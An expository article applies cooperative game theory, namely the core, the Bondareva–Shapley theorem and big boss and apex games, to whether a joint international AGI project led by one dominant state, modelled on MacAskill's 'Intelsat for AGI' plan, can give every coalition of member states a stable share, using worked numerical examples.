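# Whether a joint AGI project can satisfy every group of states when one state could do nearly as well alone

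## What does it mean for an AGI-sharing agreement to have an empty core?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do. Some definitions are more demanding than others. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) uses a demanding one: an AGI is a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, more cheaply than humans at any level of skill.

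Several governments could build AGI together by pooling their money, chips and researchers. MacAskill counts a project as international when more than one government sponsors it and has meaningful oversight of it. The members would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can sign agreements, has a standard test for whether a division can last. A division passes if no member or group of members could do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions that pass. Sometimes the core is empty, which means that however the members divide the gains, at least one member or group could do better by leaving.

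### One proposal in detail

MacAskill's January 2026 plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. It would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence with one another: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes the US would refuse. He leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make Chinese membership more likely.

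| Holder | Share of equity |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members, including companies | 23% |

Votes come with equity, except that companies that buy in get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the US has by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US and the other founders together hold 67% of the votes, so if they all agree, they exceed the two-thirds threshold by a third of a percentage point.

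The draft treaty in the plan's appendix keeps the two-thirds vote but does not repeat the founders' rule. This could matter because, if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the equity that countries hold, the US alone would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds.

In exchange for their shares, members ban all frontier training runs (the training of the most capable models) outside the project. The draft treaty is again less strict, since it lets members train models using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if the project approves and can check that the result will not automate AI research. Countries outside the project that also refrain from frontier training are in good standing and get restricted access to the models, part of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI against their sovereignty. Members exclude all other countries from AI-related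 trade.

MacAskill is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the papers around the plan, describes most of them as closer to work in progress than to finished research. For judging stability, though, the reasoning behind the 52% is more useful than the exact figure. MacAskill defends the figure as feasible because the US already dominates AI and would most likely continue to do so without a joint project. The American share therefore has to be at least as good as what the US could get alone. But the plan also has a small group of other democracies form a bloc before bargaining with the US. That bloc has its own alternatives, so a lasting division has to satisfy both the bloc and the US.

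### Coalitions, worth and the core

A coalition is any group of states that could act together, from a single state to the grand coalition N, which contains every state in the game. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff that S can secure on its own. The leader, L, is the state furthest ahead in AI, and v(L) is its solo option. What a departing group can secure depends partly on how the remaining states react, so every v(S) includes a guess about their reaction.

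A single number can describe what a coalition can achieve only if its members can divide that value as they like. To do so, they need to make side payments in money or something else they all value alike. Equity in a project works fairly well for this. Control over a superhuman AI system is harder to trade for cash, and a state that cares mainly about control may not accept any sum in its place.

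Most treatments also assume that the game is superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose in total by merging. Course notes from Ohio State University give the condition as v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. This is plausible for an AGI project, where partners bring chips and talent, but it may not hold. MacAskill's own list of drawbacks includes bureaucracy, which could let competitors catch up, and the difficulty of keeping secrets among more actors.

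Now take three states: the leader L and two followers, A and B. Write x(L), x(A) and x(B) for what each receives. A division is in the core if it meets all of these conditions:

- The members share out exactly what the project makes: x(L) + x(A) + x(B) = v(N).
- No state does better alone: x(L) ≥ v(L), x(A) ≥ v(A) and x(B) ≥ v(B).
- No pair does better together: x(L) + x(A) ≥ v(LA), x(L) + x(B) ≥ v(LB) and x(A) + x(B) ≥ v(AB).

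That makes six inequalities and one equation. With MacAskill's nine founders there would be 510 inequalities. The economist Francis Edgeworth had a version of the core in 1881, and the mathematician Donald Gillies helped give it its modern form in the 1950s. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, counts the core among the most central concepts of the field.

This analysis assumes that agreements are binding. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, assume that any set of players can form a coalition and sign a binding agreement, and the glossary of the Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science (2017) includes the same assumption in its definition of a cooperative game. The assumption applies to breakaway groups as well as to the joint project, so if L and A leave together, each can rely on the other to honour their new deal.

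Since a state bound by a treaty cannot simply leave, the core is best read as a test that applies when states are free to choose, either before they sign or when the terms come up for renewal. MacAskill's draft treaty creates such a moment, because its arrangements are interim and the members must replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. To guard against the US taking everything once AGI exists, the plan also gives the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres and, if the technology allows, splits the encrypted model among the founders.

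### An easy game with three states

Suppose the leader can secure 80 alone and each of the two followers can secure 2 alone. The leader and one follower can secure 88 together, the two followers can secure 6, and all three can secure 100. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any real state could get.

Consider the division (86, 7, 7), in which the leader gets 86 and each follower 7.

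| Coalition | Worth on its own | Receives under (86, 7, 7) | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 80 | 86 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| L and A | 88 | 93 | 5 |
| L and B | 88 | 93 | 5 |
| A and B | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every coalition receives at least its worth, so this division is in the core, as are many others. The leader must get at least 80, or it will leave and work alone. It can get at most 94, because the two followers will leave as a pair unless they get at least 6 between them. The divisions (80, 10, 10) and (94, 3, 3) are both in the core, so the leader can get either amount. Neither follower can get more than 12, because the leader and the other follower could make 88 without it.

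Even though the leader here can make 80 of the total 100 by itself, many agreements are still possible. An equal split is not one of them, because it would give the leader only a third of the 100 when it can get 80 by leaving.

The division (86, 12, 2) is also in the core. A and B are identical, yet A gets six times as much as B. Even so, no coalition could make more on its own. B gets at least what it could make alone, the leader and B together get 88, exactly what they could make as a pair, and the two followers get 14, more than the 6 they could make together. Most people would call this division unfair, but the core tests only for stability. It also doesn't account for anyone outside the game. MacAskill concedes that a founding group this small is unjust to most of the world's population, but a division among the founders could still be stable.

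The usual fairness benchmark is the Shapley value, which gives each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. In the easy game, it gives the leader about 86.7 and each follower about 6.7, and this division lies inside the core. The game is convex, meaning that a state's contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins gets bigger, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) notes that the Shapley value of a convex game always belongs to the core.

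In other games, the Shapley value is outside the core. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with three players, in which player 3 can make 1 with either partner and all three together can also make only 1. The only division in the core is (0, 0, 1), while the Shapley value gives one-sixth each to players 1 and 2 and two-thirds to player 3.

A game in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) has an empty core. Each of three players gets nothing alone, any two can make 3/4 together, and all three can make 1. The game is superadditive, so staying together produces the most. But under an equal split any two players receive 2/3, and they could have 3/4 by leaving. No other split solves this, because each player belongs to two of the three pairs. The pairs' combined shares therefore always add up to 2, and at least one pair gets 2/3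 or less. Suppose players 1 and 2 leave and take 3/8 each. Player 3, who now has nothing, can offer player 1 slightly more than 3/8 to form a new pair, so player 1 has a reason to switch again.

The three players may still sign an agreement, perhaps because they are tired of haggling or unaware of their alternatives. An empty core means that whatever they sign, two of them would gain by abandoning it. No player is ahead in this game, so the core can be empty without a dominant state. Whether a strong solo option can be sufficient to make the core empty is a separate question. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Manea proves in lecture notes for an MIT course, gives an exact condition for whether the core is empty in games of any size.

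### With two states the core is almost never empty

Without B, the easy game has only two states, the leader (L) and A, which get 80 and 2 alone and 88 together. The only coalitions that can leave are the single states, so a split of the 88 is in the core if the leader gets at least 80 and A gets at least 2. The leader can therefore get anything from 80 to 86, with the rest going to A.

The argument holds whenever v(LA) ≥ v(L) + v(A). If the follower receives v(A), the leader receives v(LA) − v(A), which is at least v(L). The core is still not empty even when the leader's solo option rises from 80 to 85.9, which leaves only 0.1 to bargain over. A dominant leader can leave a single follower with almost nothing beyond what it would get alone, but it cannot make agreement impossible. With two states, the core is empty only when they produce less value together than separately, and then they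 have no reason to want a joint project.

A third state changes this because two states can now leave together. Any payment that keeps one pair in the agreement has to come from the third state, which could itself leave with either member of that pair.

### Published models mostly stop at two

Formal models of the race to AGI rarely include more than two states, and most are non-cooperative, meaning that each state chooses its own action without a binding contract. The solution is an equilibrium in which no state gains by changing only its own action.

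*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, gives a simple example. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. Exactly one of them gets AGI first and receives payoff A, while the other receives payoff B (these are not the follower states A and B above). If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. Each country is equally likely to be first if both choose the same pace. Otherwise, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half.

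If the other country stays at the baseline, matching it is worth 0.5A + 0.5B and accelerating is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. When this gain is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did. When it is negative, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, they face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost c is below 12 and a coordination game if it is above 12.

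A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the US and China as its two main players. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the basic version the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which worsens the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

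Other two-player models do have a leader. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a frontrunner and a laggard who each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. They justify using only two players on the grounds that computing power and talent are extremely concentrated, and they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race or pause, and think their results might apply to the US and China.

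The treaty-entry model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to a division of gains. The leader has an 80% chance of winning the race but may still gain by joining a treaty if the risk of doom is high enough. If the leader remains unwilling, the laggard can offer concessions, which are effectively transfers. With only two states, concessions are enough to bring the leader in whenever joining creates value, provided the laggard can make them large enough.

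A few papers do allow for more players. *Who's Driving?* (2025) models many different AGI developers and derives conditions for cooperative equilibria. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko 2026), any two participants can strike a deal through a matchmaker, which taxes the deal to fund safety research. The paper works out when a pair would rather bypass the matchmaker. Neither paper examines whether one division can satisfy every possible group at once.

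Economists calculate cores for groups of countries. *Links Are Not Enough* (November 2026) does this for countries bargaining over a coherent set of agreements, and finds that in the core the indispensable countries take everything. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published calculation of the core for an AGI project.

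## Can a strong solo option by itself rule out every division?

A strong solo option can't by itself rule out every division among three states, as long as they produce at least as much together as they would apart. It can when there are four states, because any two of the three followers could form a pair, and satisfying every possible pair may require giving the three more than they could ever make together.

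Both answers come from the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which gives the exact condition for a core to be empty. Olga Bondareva published it in Russian in 1963. Lloyd Shapley found it independently, and RAND issued his version as the memorandum *On Balanced Sets and Cores*.

### The theorem as a timetable

Suppose each state can divide its year among several coalitions but must fill the whole year, working alone for part of it if necessary. If every member spends half its year in a coalition, that coalition earns half its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when the states cannot earn more than v(N) in total, however they allocate their time.

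In symbols, let λ(S) ≥ 0 be the share of the year for which coalition S runs. The shares are balancing weights if, for each state, the weights of all the coalitions that include it add up to 1. The game is balanced, and so has a non-empty core, if every set of balancing weights satisfies

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, interpret the weights in much this way, with each player devoting fractions of "himself" to different coalitions. The fractions are a way to add up the alternatives that different groups have at the same time, and states aren't expected to actually divide their time like this.

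The simplest timetables split the states into separate groups that run all year, which only tests whether the states would make more by breaking up. Timetables with part-time coalitions test more. In the earlier game, three players make nothing alone, 3/4 in any pair and 1 all together. If each of the three pairs runs for half the year, each player is occupied all year and the pairs earn 3 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/8 in total. This is more than the 1 that all three make together, so the core is empty.

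Half of the proof is short. If a division x is in the core, the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). Multiplying each of these inequalities by λ(S) and adding them up counts each state's share exactly once, because the weights of the coalitions containing that state add up to 1. The shares total v(N), so v(N) must be at least Σ λ(S) v(S). If even one timetable earns more than v(N), then the core is empty.

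The converse is harder: if the core is empty, some timetable must reveal it. Fischer's lecture notes on cooperative games prove this with linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best value of a sum under linear constraints. Start with the smallest budget that could give every coalition at least its worth:

minimise Σ x(i), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S,

where x(S) is what the members of S receive in total. The grand coalition is one of these coalitions, so the budget can't be below v(N). If it equals v(N), the core is non-empty. If it is higher, the project doesn't make enough to satisfy everyone.

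Every linear programme has a second programme associated with it, called its dual. The dual of this one is to choose the balancing weights that maximise Σ λ(S) v(S). By the strong duality theorem, the two programmes have the same optimal value, so the smallest budget that satisfies every coalition equals the most the players can earn under any timetable. In the game where each pair is worth 3/4, both are 9/8, because each player would need 3/8.

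Bondareva used this duality, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones, as *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) recounts. Both approaches rest on the same separating hyperplane theorem, according to *The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022).

Only finitely many of the infinitely many possible timetables need checking, one for each minimal collection of coalitions. A collection is minimal if no smaller part of it could fill every state's year. Each minimal collection has only one possible set of weights, as Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025) note in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, so it gives a single condition. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) calls the theorem in this form "sharp" because no shorter list of collections would be enough.

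Leaving out the grand coalition, three states have 5 such conditions and four states have 41. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, prove that the number for n states approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! as n grows. For the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, the formula gives about 26 quadrillion. This is probably too high, because the formula gives large overestimates for small groups (341 for four states). Still, for nine states it is much easier to solve the budget problem directly, since it has only 511 constraints.

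### With three states, only a pointless project fails

Dehez and Pacini (2024) list the five conditions for three players in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*. Here they are with the numbers from the easy game.

| Condition | In the easy game |
| --- | --- |
| v(L) + v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(N) | 80 + 2 + 2 = 84 ≤ 100 |
| v(LA) + v(B) ≤ v(N) | 88 + 2 = 90 ≤ 100 |
| v(LB) + v(A) ≤ v(N) | 88 + 2 = 90 ≤ 100 |
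| v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N) | 80 + 6 = 86 ≤ 100 |
| v(LA) + v(LB) + v(AB) ≤ 2v(N) | 88 + 88 + 6 = 182 ≤ 200 |

The solo option v(L) appears in two rows, v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N) and v(L) + v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(N). Only the first matters, because it implies the second in a superadditive game, where the two followers make at least as much together as separately.

Superadditivity requires that v(L) + v(AB) ≤ v(N). This fails only if the leader and the pair of followers would make more apart than together, and then there is no reason to have a joint project.

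A stronger solo option narrows the core. If v(L) in the easy game rises from 80 to 90, the range of what the leader can get shrinks from 80–94 to 90–94. If v(L) is 94, the leader must get exactly 94, and the followers divide the other 6. At 95 the core is empty, but at that point the leader and the followers would make 101 by separating, more than the 100 they make together.

(For the game to stay superadditive, the leader's pairs have to become more valuable as well. With v(L) at 94, the leader and one follower must be worth at least 96. The last condition in the table still holds, since 96 + 96 + 6 = 198.)

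Dehez and Pacini's own example has the same feature. Their three players can make 25, 15 and 20 alone. Players 1 and 2 can make 40, players 1 and 3 can make 69, and players 2 and 3 can make 66. The core is non-empty only if all three together make at least 91, which is player 1's 25 plus the other pair's 66. The condition on the three pairs requires only 87.5. So if the total is 90, player 1's solo option empties the core, but the players would also make more in total, 91, if player 1 worked alone and the other two worked together.

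The condition on the three pairs doesn't include v(L), the value the leader can get alone, so a strong solo option isn't enough to make it fail. The condition can still fail in a superadditive game, for instance when the leader needs a partner but either follower would do.

A bigger lead can even make it possible to satisfy every group. In *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, Wolansky studies three agents who serve customers and differ in skill and capacity. If each customer's value is multiplied by the skill of whoever serves them, the core is non-empty when the best agent's skill exceeds the second-best agent's by a large enough factor. Suppose, for example, that the customers' values rise evenly from zero, and that the best agent can serve half of them and each of the others a quarter. The required factor is then 2. The best agent makes three-quarters of the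 joint total alone whatever its lead, so its solo share can't decide whether the core is empty. A larger lead helps because it raises what the three make together without raising what the other two could make without the best agent.

### The leader's share of the total is a poor guide

Suppose the leader has an asset that adds the same amount, d, to the value of every coalition containing the leader, including the leader alone and the grand coalition. Any core division of the original game becomes a core division of the new one if the leader's share rises by d. Each coalition containing the leader then needs d more and receives d more, while the other coalitions need and receive the same as before.

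Setting d = 900 in the easy game lets the leader make 980 alone and all three states make 1,000 together. The division (86, 7, 7) becomes (986, 7, 7), and the margins don't change. The agreement is therefore exactly as stable, even though the leader can now make 98% of the total alone, up from 80%.

The same is true of the theorem's conditions, because the weights on the leader's coalitions add up to 1. Adding d to the value of each of those coalitions therefore raises both sides of every condition by d. In *On the set of balanced games*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025) prove more generally that adding or subtracting the same amount, however large, from the value of every coalition containing a given player never empties a non-empty core.

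The effect of a stronger leader therefore depends on where its strength comes from. A US advantage that a joint project would inherit in full raises v(L) and v(N) by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the bargaining. But if the US learns to do for itself what its partners would have contributed, v(L) rises while v(N) stays the same, as in the next game.

### Four states with a core that disappears

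Add a third follower, C. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Coalition | Worth |
| --- | --- |
| One follower alone | 0 |
| Any two followers, or all three | 12 |
| The leader alone, or with one follower | v(L) |
| The leader with two followers | v(L) + 12 |
| All four | 100 |

Any two of the three followers can run a modest rival project, and the third adds nothing to it. If only one or two followers join the leader, the group produces no more than the leader would alone plus what those followers would without it. The extra value comes only when all four states join.

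When v(L) = 80, the division (82, 6, 6, 6) is in the core. The leader gets 2 more than it could make alone, and any two followers get 12, which is what they could make as a pair. The leader and one follower get 88 and could make 80 on their own. The leader and two followers get 94 and could make 92, and the three followers get 18 and could make 12.

If v(L) rises to 85 and v(N) stays at 100, the game is still superadditive. The four states can make at most 97 if they split up, so breaking up would waste at least 3. The leader has to get at least 85, which leaves at most 15 for the followers. Giving them 5 each fails because any two of them would get 10 together and could make 12. Giving A and B 6 each leaves C with 3, so A and C get only 9 together, which is also less than 12.

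No other split works either. As in the game with pairs worth 3/4, each follower belongs to two pairs, so adding up what the three pairs receive counts every follower's share twice. If every pair gets at least 12, that sum is at least 36, so the followers need at least 18 in total, but only 15 is left.

If the leader works alone all year and each pair of followers works together for half the year, they earn a total of 85 + 1/2 × (12 + 12 + 12) = 103, which is 3 more than the joint project makes.

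The threshold is v(L) = 82:

| v(L) | Most the states can make if they split up | Left for the followers after v(L) | Core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 92 | 20 | The leader gets 80 to 82 |
| 82 | 94 | 18 | Only (82, 6, 6, 6) |
| 85 | 97 | 15 | Empty |
| 88 | 100 | 12 | Empty |
| 90 | 102 | 10 | Empty |

If the solo option is worth more than 88, the states are better off apart, so they lose nothing when the core is empty. Between 82 and 88, they would make more together than in any set of separate groups, but no division satisfies everyone. The three-state game had no such range.

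The solo option matters here even though Shapley and Shubik note a shortcut that removes it from the conditions. In a superadditive game, we can ignore any minimal collection that contains two coalitions with no member in common. This leaves one condition for three states and 11 for four. The leader alone shares no member with any coalition that excludes it, so v(L) by itself never appears in the remaining conditions.

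But superadditivity means that any larger coalition including the leader can make at least what the leader makes alone plus what the other members make together. If the leader can make 85 and two followers can make 12, the three of them must be able to make at least 97. One of the 11 remaining conditions gives half the year each to LAB, LAC and BC, which together earn 1/2 × (97 + 97 + 12) = 103, the same total as before.

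With three states this carry-over does no harm. The leader's pairs must be worth at least v(L) + v(A) and v(L) + v(B). If they are worth exactly that, the condition on the three pairs becomes

[v(L) + v(AB)] + [v(L) + v(A) + v(B)] ≤ 2v(N).

Each bracket is the total the states would get if they split up in a particular way. In a superadditive game, neither total can exceed v(N), so the condition always holds.

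### Why the followers need 18 when they can make only 12

The game among the three followers alone has an empty core, because any two of them can make as much as all three. If the three received 12 in total, they would get as much as they could make together, but at least one pair would get less than the 12 it could make by itself.

The lecture *Cooperative Games: Definition and the Core* (Strass, 2026) gives an example in which three hospitals need X-ray machines. A $5 million machine can serve two of them and a $9 million machine can serve all three. Compared with buying a small machine each, two hospitals save $5 million by sharing and three save $6 million. But for every pair to get at least the $5 million it could save on its own, the three would need to save $7.5 million.

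Shapley and Shubik call the larger figure the cover of the group. It is the most its members could earn by dividing their time among coalitions within the group. By the duality argument, it is also the smallest total that would satisfy all those coalitions. The cover is $7.5 million for the three hospitals and 18 for the three followers.

A group like this can still belong to a larger game with a core, if the larger coalition produces enough extra to cover the group's shortfall. Shapley and Shubik give an example with four players. Any two of the first three players can make 1, any three of the four can also make 1, and all four together can make 2. A player alone makes nothing, and the fourth player with only one partner also makes nothing. The division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is in the core, although the first three players have no core by themselves.

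Multiplying every coalition's worth by 12, then adding 76 to the worth of every coalition containing the fourth player, who becomes the leader, turns this game into the four-state game above with v(L) = 76. The equal division becomes (82, 6, 6, 6). Neither step can empty the core. Raising the leader's solo option further while the joint total stays at 100 does empty it, once less than 18 remains for the three followers together.

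### How much the leader can get

The followers could leave as one group, so they have to receive at least their joint worth. This puts a general ceiling on the leader's share:

x(L) ≤ v(N) − v(all followers together).

If the leader's solo option is above this ceiling, the core is empty. In a superadditive three-state game with a non-empty core, the leader can always get the full ceiling amount, so the limit in the easy game was exactly 100 − 6 = 94. In the four-state game, the ceiling is 88, but the leader can get at most 82.

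The stricter limit uses the followers' cover instead of their joint worth, which gives 100 − 18 = 82. Even 82 may not be reachable in every game, because coalitions that include the leader can impose further limits.

They impose none if the leader adds nothing special to a partial group, so that its coalition with any followers short of all of them is worth just v(L) plus what those followers could make without it. The core is then non-empty exactly when

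v(L) + (cover of the followers) ≤ v(N).

Suppose the followers get their cover, divided so that every group of them is satisfied, and the leader gets the rest. If the rest is at least v(L), then any coalition of the leader and some followers also gets at least what it could make on its own. If the rest is less than v(L), no other division works, because the followers won't accept less than their cover.

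In games of this kind, a strong solo option can make a worthwhile project unstable only if the followers' cover exceeds their joint worth. These two values are always equal in a superadditive game with two followers, because the only groups are the two individuals and the pair. They can differ when there are three followers.

In the four-state game, the core is empty although cooperation pays when the solo value is between 82 and 88. This range depends on how little the third follower adds. If all three followers could make 15 together instead of 12, the range would shrink to 82–85, and if they could make 18, it would disappear. It would also disappear if the rival project needed all three followers, because a pair of followers could then make nothing on its own and 12 would be enough to satisfy all three.

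More followers don't necessarily make it harder to satisfy every group. Fischer's notes describe an expedition that has found treasure, each piece of which takes two people to carry home. With an even number of people (at least four), the only core division is an equal one. With an odd number of three or more, the core is empty, because someone is always left without a partner and can offer to replace somebody else. Similarly, suppose each pair of followers can make 12 and the output of separate pairs adds up. Four followers can make 24, which is just enough to give every pair 12. Five can also make only 24, but they would need 30.

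For a real project, it matters whether the followers could replace one another. If a rival project would need all four of the countries that MacAskill includes for their role in the chip supply, a few of them leaving together would have little leverage, and the gap could be small or zero. If any two or three rich democracies with data centres and researchers could build much the same rival, the followers would be more like the three in the four-state game, and a rising American solo option could empty the core while a joint project was still worth having.

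## What changes if the leader needs one partner but not all of them?

With three states, the core of a worthwhile project can be empty if the leader needs a partner but either follower is enough. Because each follower can replace the other, neither can get much from the project, and the two may then do better working together without the leader.

Here is an example, again with illustrative numbers.

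| Coalition | Worth |
| --- | --- |
| The leader alone | 80 |
| One follower alone | 2 |
| The leader and one follower | 97 |
| The two followers | 15 |
| All three | 100 |

The game is superadditive. In separate groups, the states can make at most 99, when the leader works with one follower and the other follower works alone, so a joint project is still worth having.

Once the leader has one follower, adding the other raises the project's value by only 3, from 97 to 100. If either follower got more than 3, the leader and the other follower would have less than 97 between them and could do better on their own. The followers can therefore get at most 6 in total, but they could make 15 as a pair. The only Bondareva–Shapley condition that fails is the one on the three pairs, which are worth 209 in total, more than twice the 100 that all three states make together. To satisfy every pair, the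 project would have to make 104.5, with 89.5 for the leader and 7.5 for each follower.

None of these steps uses the 80 that the leader can make alone. The core would still be empty if that amount were 0, or if it were 85, the highest value that keeps the game superadditive.

### The cycle of counter-offers

Suppose the states start from (86, 7, 7), which was in the core of the easy game. The leader and A now get 93 together but could make 97 without B. They drop B and share the gain of 4 equally. B, now alone with 2, then makes A a better offer. The table shows one possible path, in which each new pair shares its gain equally.

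| Who agrees | Leader | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 86 | 7 | 7 |
| Leader and A | 88 | 9 | 2 |
| A and B | 80 | 11 | 4 |
| Leader and B | 86.5 | 2 | 10.5 |
| A and B | 80 | 3.25 | 11.75 |
| Leader and A | 86.9 | 10.1 | 2 |

The offers never settle, because the state outside a pair can always make one of its members a better offer. If the leader works with A, B can outbid A unless the leader already gets 95 or more. In that case A gets at most 2 of the pair's 97, and B can easily win A over. If the two followers work together, the leader can win over either of them, since it gives up only the 80 it makes alone to make 97 with a partner.

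On this path the states settle into a loop of four deals. The leader gets about 86.8 when it has a partner and 80 when it doesn't. If each deal lasts equally long, the leader averages 83.4 and each follower 6.8, for a total of 97. All three would be better off with a lasting division of (84.4, 7.8, 7.8). That division isn't in the core either, since the leader and A could make 97 together, more than the 92.2 it gives them.

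The economist Ronald Coase made much the same point about an older example. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen had described three firms, a laundry and two polluters, that could earn $40,000 together. The three pairs could earn $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000. These add up to $82,000, more than twice the $40,000, so the core is empty. Aivazian and Callen expected the firms to renegotiate endlessly. Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981), accepted their arithmetic and followed the offers for six rounds. The firms' average earnings settled at a combined $39,000, and he argued that firms able to foresee this would all prefer to share the $40,000.

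Coase also found the contracts in the story peculiar, since the parties could break them at will, and he thought penalties for leaving would hold the three-way deal together. His objection suggests reading the cycle as a series of proposals that the states make before they sign anything, though it doesn't show that the core is non-empty. In that case delay hurts the three states, because they work alone and make only 84 until they sign.

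### Why the easy game has a core

The easy game differs from this one-partner game only in what pairs can make. Each state can make the same amount alone in both games, and all the states together can make the same total. The difference is clearer if we subtract what each coalition's members could make alone from what they can make together.

| Gain over working alone | Easy game | One-partner game |
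| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader and one follower | 6 | 15 |
| The two followers | 2 | 11 |
| All three | 16 | 16 |

In the easy game, a pair can get at most 6 of the 16 that cooperation among all three states is worth, so it needs the third state for most of the gain. In the one-partner game, the leader and one follower can get 15 of the 16 without the third state. After the subtraction, the leader doesn't look very special in this game, since pairs that include it gain 15 and the pair without it gains 11.

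For a superadditive game with three states, the condition on the pairs can also be written as

v(AB) ≤ [v(N) − v(LB)] + [v(N) − v(LA)].

The left side is what the followers can make together. The right side is the most the project can give them, which is what A adds to the other two plus what B adds to the other two. In the easy game, the followers can make 6 together, and the project can give them up to 24. In the one-partner game, they can make 15, but the project can give them only up to 6.

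A core could therefore reappear in two ways. If the followers could make only 6 together, (94, 3, 3) would satisfy every group. If the leader and one follower could make only 92.5, (85, 7.5, 7.5) would. The second case is a little counterintuitive because a project can become more stable when its members are worse at working in pairs.

### Leaders that nobody can do without

Shigeo Muto, Mikio Nakayama, Jos Potters and Stef Tijs introduced big boss games in 1988 to study a single dominant player. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players*, give three defining conditions:

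- A coalition never loses value when more players join.
- Any coalition without the boss is worth nothing.
- When several of the other players, known as weak players, leave a coalition of everyone, the loss is at least the sum of what each would take away by leaving alone.

The standard example is a trader who holds information that several others want. The others can't produce anything without it.

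The first two conditions guarantee that a big boss game has a core. If the boss receives everything, a coalition without the boss has no reason to leave, because it can make nothing on its own. A coalition with the boss has no reason to leave either, because it already receives all of v(N) and can't make more than that.

Under the third condition, the other stable divisions are exactly those that give each weak player between zero and what it adds to everyone else, with the boss getting the rest. A coalition containing the boss can't gain by leaving. The players outside it receive at most the sum of their separate contributions, and by the third condition that sum is no more than the value the coalition would lose without them.

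The one-partner game becomes a big boss game if the followers can make nothing without the leader, either alone or as a pair. Suppose the leader can make 80 alone, 97 with one follower and 100 with both, as before. Each follower still adds only 3, so its position is just as weak. Each can get between 0 and 3, and the leader gets between 94 and 100.

The Shapley value would give each follower about 3.8 here, which is outside the core because a follower adds 17 as the leader's first partner but only 3 as the second. Guardiola and Meca note that the Shapley value generally gives the boss less than the middle of the core does, and that the two are equal only if the game is convex.

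Weak players can do even worse under the core. Zinchenko's *On Polytope of (0-1)-normal Big Boss Games* compares games with a boss and five identical weak players. In one game, the boss needs any one of the five to produce a total payoff of 1, and in another it needs any four. In both, the only division in the core gives the boss everything, because any single weak player can be replaced by another. The Shapley value gives the boss five-sixths in the first game but only one-third in the second.

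*Clan games* (Potters, Poos and colleagues, 1989) replaces the single boss with a group, the clan. No coalition can make anything unless it includes every clan member. The core exists here too, because the clan members can divide everything among themselves and the others can make nothing on their own.

Suppose that neither the leader nor A can make anything without the other, that they can make 97 together, and that adding B raises the total to 100. B can get between 0 and 3. The leader and A can divide the rest in any way, even if A takes all of it. A state can therefore be indispensable even if it could make little alone.

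### When the followers can unite

Apex games also have one major player, called the apex player, but the others can win without it. *Demand commitment bargaining* (Bennett and van Damme, 1990) defines these games by two kinds of profitable coalition: the apex player with any one minor player, or all the minor players together. Both kinds win the same prize.

Suppose there is a leader and three followers, A, B and C, and a winning coalition still wins if more players join it. The leader and A could win the whole prize, so they will leave unless B and C get nothing. The leader and B could also win it, so A must get nothing too. But if all three followers get nothing, they can unite and take the prize from the leader. The core is therefore empty, and it is empty with any number of followers from two up.

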